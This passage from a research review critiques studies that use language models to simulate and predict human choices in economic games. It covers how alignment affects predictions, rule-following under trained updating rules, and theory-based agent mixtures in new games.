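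The comparison also doesn't show why base models do better once there is a history. They may have learned how people retaliate and build trust, or they may just be better at continuing a pattern, as critics suspect of Centaur. Comparing both models with a rule that predicts each person will repeat their previous choice would help distinguish these explanations.

*Words or Deeds?* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Eight newer aligned models predict the decisions of people who talk with AI agents over five games. The researchers separately vary which earlier decisions and which parts of the dialogue the model sees, in 19 combinations. If accuracy depends mainly on the earlier decisions, a model may be continuing a pattern of behaviour without making much use of the dialogue. The study measures accuracy with AUC, which has the same weakness as correlation because it depends only on how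 the model ranks the cases.

### Why alignment might change the predictions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* argues that alignment moves a model from what people do towards what they approve of. In a common form of alignment training, the ideal result is

aligned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / s)

where a larger *s* keeps the model closer to the base version. Suppose a base model gives a 40% probability to retaliating after a bad deal and 60% to forgiving, and the reward for forgiving is higher by 1. If *s* is 0.5, the probability of retaliating drops to 8%. The model would then underestimate how often real people retaliate. In a game with only one round, there is nothing to retaliate against, so the same training would do less harm.

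The one-shot games provide some support for this account. People's choice rates correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62, and the aligned models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than the base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average). A general loss of ability from alignment would not explain why the aligned models predict better in these games.

However, the argument combines two standards that can conflict: equilibrium play and behaviour that people approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, but the people who rate a model's answers may prefer cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of the base and aligned versions of Llama-3 8B in this game. The base model had a stronger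 tendency to cooperate, and the aligned version shifted towards defection in its final layer, so in this model at least, alignment did not create the preference for cooperation. The study covers the model's own play rather than its predictions of people, but its results make it less likely that a simple shift towards approved behaviour is the full explanation.

The choice between base and aligned models may not matter much for a forecaster who has some human data. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B in the hotel game by about five percentage points, and none of the models in the 120 pairs were fine-tuned on the choices they were used to predict.

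### Telling a model which updating rule to follow

A language model that plays a person usually has one default way of responding to evidence. Cheng and colleagues tried to vary this in their Old Bailey game by telling the model which updating rule and parameters to use. When the most incriminating evidence came first, GPT-5 convicted 87% of defendants after the first round if told to follow Bayes's rule, and 26% if told to use affine distortion halfway towards the prior. When that evidence came last, Grether's rule with β = 2 raised the first-round conviction rate from 22% to 40%.

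Under the equations, neither rule should have changed any of these verdicts, although the changes look plausible because the first rule weakens the evidence and the second strengthens it. The court started from a 50% probability of guilt, and its payoffs favour conviction whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. Moving a belief halfway back to 50%, or squaring the odds, leaves it on the same side of 50%. GPT-5 must therefore have used a higher threshold for conviction than the payoffs implied, or departed from the equations in some other way. Cheng and colleagues gave the models no numerical threshold for conviction, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone how accurately a model followed its updating rule.

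The models also convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes's rule. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a primacy effect. Only the final round tests this fairly, because before then the court has seen different evidence depending on the order. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, people who judged a case item by item showed the opposite effect.

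Small models followed the rules less reliably, so Cheng and colleagues trained three of them by reinforcement learning. The closer a model's stated belief was to the formula's answer, the higher its reward. On 150 test cases, training reduced the average error from 24 to 18 percentage points for Llama-3.1 8B, from 27 to 17 for Qwen-2.5 7B, and from 28 to 23 for Mistral 7B. The 26.5% reduction that the paper highlights is the average of the three relative reductions.

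Most of the parameters in this test were inside the training range, although Cheng and colleagues describe them as outside it. In training, α and β ranged from 0 to 2, and the test used values from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 1.6 to 2. The weight χ in the other rules ranged from 0.5 to 1 in training, and the test used values below 0.08 or above 0.92. Only the low values of χ were new, and they make up about a third of the test. In another third, χ was so high that the evidence has almost no effect under the rule, and a model that always answered 50% would have been close to correct.

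The models had more difficulty with rules they had not trained on. After training only on Grether's rule, all three models followed Bayes's rule more closely, which makes sense because Bayes's rule is a special case of Grether's. But their errors on motivated updating increased by six to eight points.

### Does matching an equation mean matching people?

A model that follows an equation perfectly is only as realistic as the equation. Cheng and colleagues' human study checked the ratings of evidence strength they used to calculate the correct belief, but it doesn't test whether the equation is realistic. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the ratings, and 35 online workers were asked to check them for 435 items and change any that seemed wrong. The workers changed 229 of them, and the original and final ratings correlated at 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence.

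This moderately supports the ratings, but the workers saw the model's numbers first, which probably made their answers closer to the model's. They also gave no verdicts and did not report how their beliefs changed as the evidence arrived. The study therefore tests the inputs to the updating rules, but not whether people follow those rules.

Cheng and colleagues fitted α and β to real verdicts. They gave seven language models these values and a fitted conviction threshold, then compared the models' verdicts with the historical ones in ten sessions. They also tried describing the judge's tendencies in words. Five of the seven models matched more verdicts with the numbers than with the descriptions, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2% with the numbers and 71.1% with the descriptions. The two Llama models did about two points better with the descriptions.

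However, the researchers fitted the numbers to verdicts from the same sessions and report no split between cases for fitting and cases for testing, so the prompts contained information about the answers. Fitting on one half of each session and testing on the other would solve this. The test also needs two more baselines: always predicting the more common verdict in each session, and using the fitted equation without a language model. If the equation alone matched 80% of verdicts, the language model would add nothing to the prediction.

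Cheng and colleagues also used simulated courts to train models in the prosecution's role. Models trained against courts with a mixture of updating rules changed the court's belief by 2.5% to 12% more on average than models trained against Bayesian courts only. GPT-5 mini played the court in both training and testing, so the gain may not hold with real people. Raifer and colleagues' hotel adviser did better in simulation than with real people.

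### Theory-based agents in new games

A prompt can fit one data set very well and be useless for the next. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In an earlier experiment with 108 students, most asked for 17 or 18. GPT-4o, without special instructions, asked for 19 in 87% of its attempts.

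Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which describe how many steps ahead a player thinks, and chose the mixture that best reproduced the students' choices. For comparison, they did the same with prompts such as "always pick 17". This second mixture fitted the students' choices perfectly, because each prompt produces one number. But it did worse than GPT-4o without instructions on two variants of the game, while the mixture based on reasoning did much better. An instruction to pick 17 makes no sense in a new version where players choose a number from 1 to 10.

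For the main test, which was much broader, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it. They drew 1,500 of these at random, and 4,249 people each played one game once. Because the draw was random, the average result applies to the whole collection, not only to the games people played.

On average, the theory-based agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o without instructions did. The ratio was 1.48 compared with a cognitive hierarchy model, in which people reason different numbers of steps ahead, and 1.38 compared with Nash equilibrium, but only 1.22 compared with giving every option the same probability. GPT-4o, the cognitive hierarchy model and Nash equilibrium must therefore have done worse than equal probabilities. In a game with ten options, where equal probabilities give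 each option 10%, the ratios correspond to about 12% for the theory-based agents, 9% for Nash equilibrium, and 8% for both GPT-4o and the cognitive hierarchy model.

The researchers took the value of the cognitive hierarchy model's one parameter from earlier studies, but a value fitted to similar games might have worked better. They also mixed 20% random choice into the predictions of the agents and Nash equilibrium, so that an unexpected choice would not have a probability of zero. The theory-based agents still had the advantage with other percentages of random choice.

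These results concern how groups of people play a game for the first time. Because nobody had a history of play and there were only about three people per game, the test can't show whether the agents could predict a particular person. A researcher could try the same approach in the hotel game, with prompts that describe different reactions to misleading praise, choosing the mixture of prompts using sessions with some advisers and testing it on sessions with other advisers.

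### Simulated people in longer sessions

A language model that makes realistic first choices may still behave unrealistically over a whole session. Horowitz and Plonsky's language models had roughly the right average choice rates but didn't reproduce people's delayed reactions to rare events. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore examines behaviour over repeated rounds and compares models that receive the history of earlier rounds with models that don't.

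Deciding how much history to show a language model is difficult. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and language models play the same repeated games against the same programmed opponents, and one of the games lasts 150 trials. The models see only the last ten trials, partly to approximate human working memory and partly to save money. But the delayed influence of a rare event usually peaks after the event has left this window, so a model could reproduce it only through the event's effect on its own later choices. Showing the model all 150 trials would remove that limit but would also give it a perfect record, which no person has.
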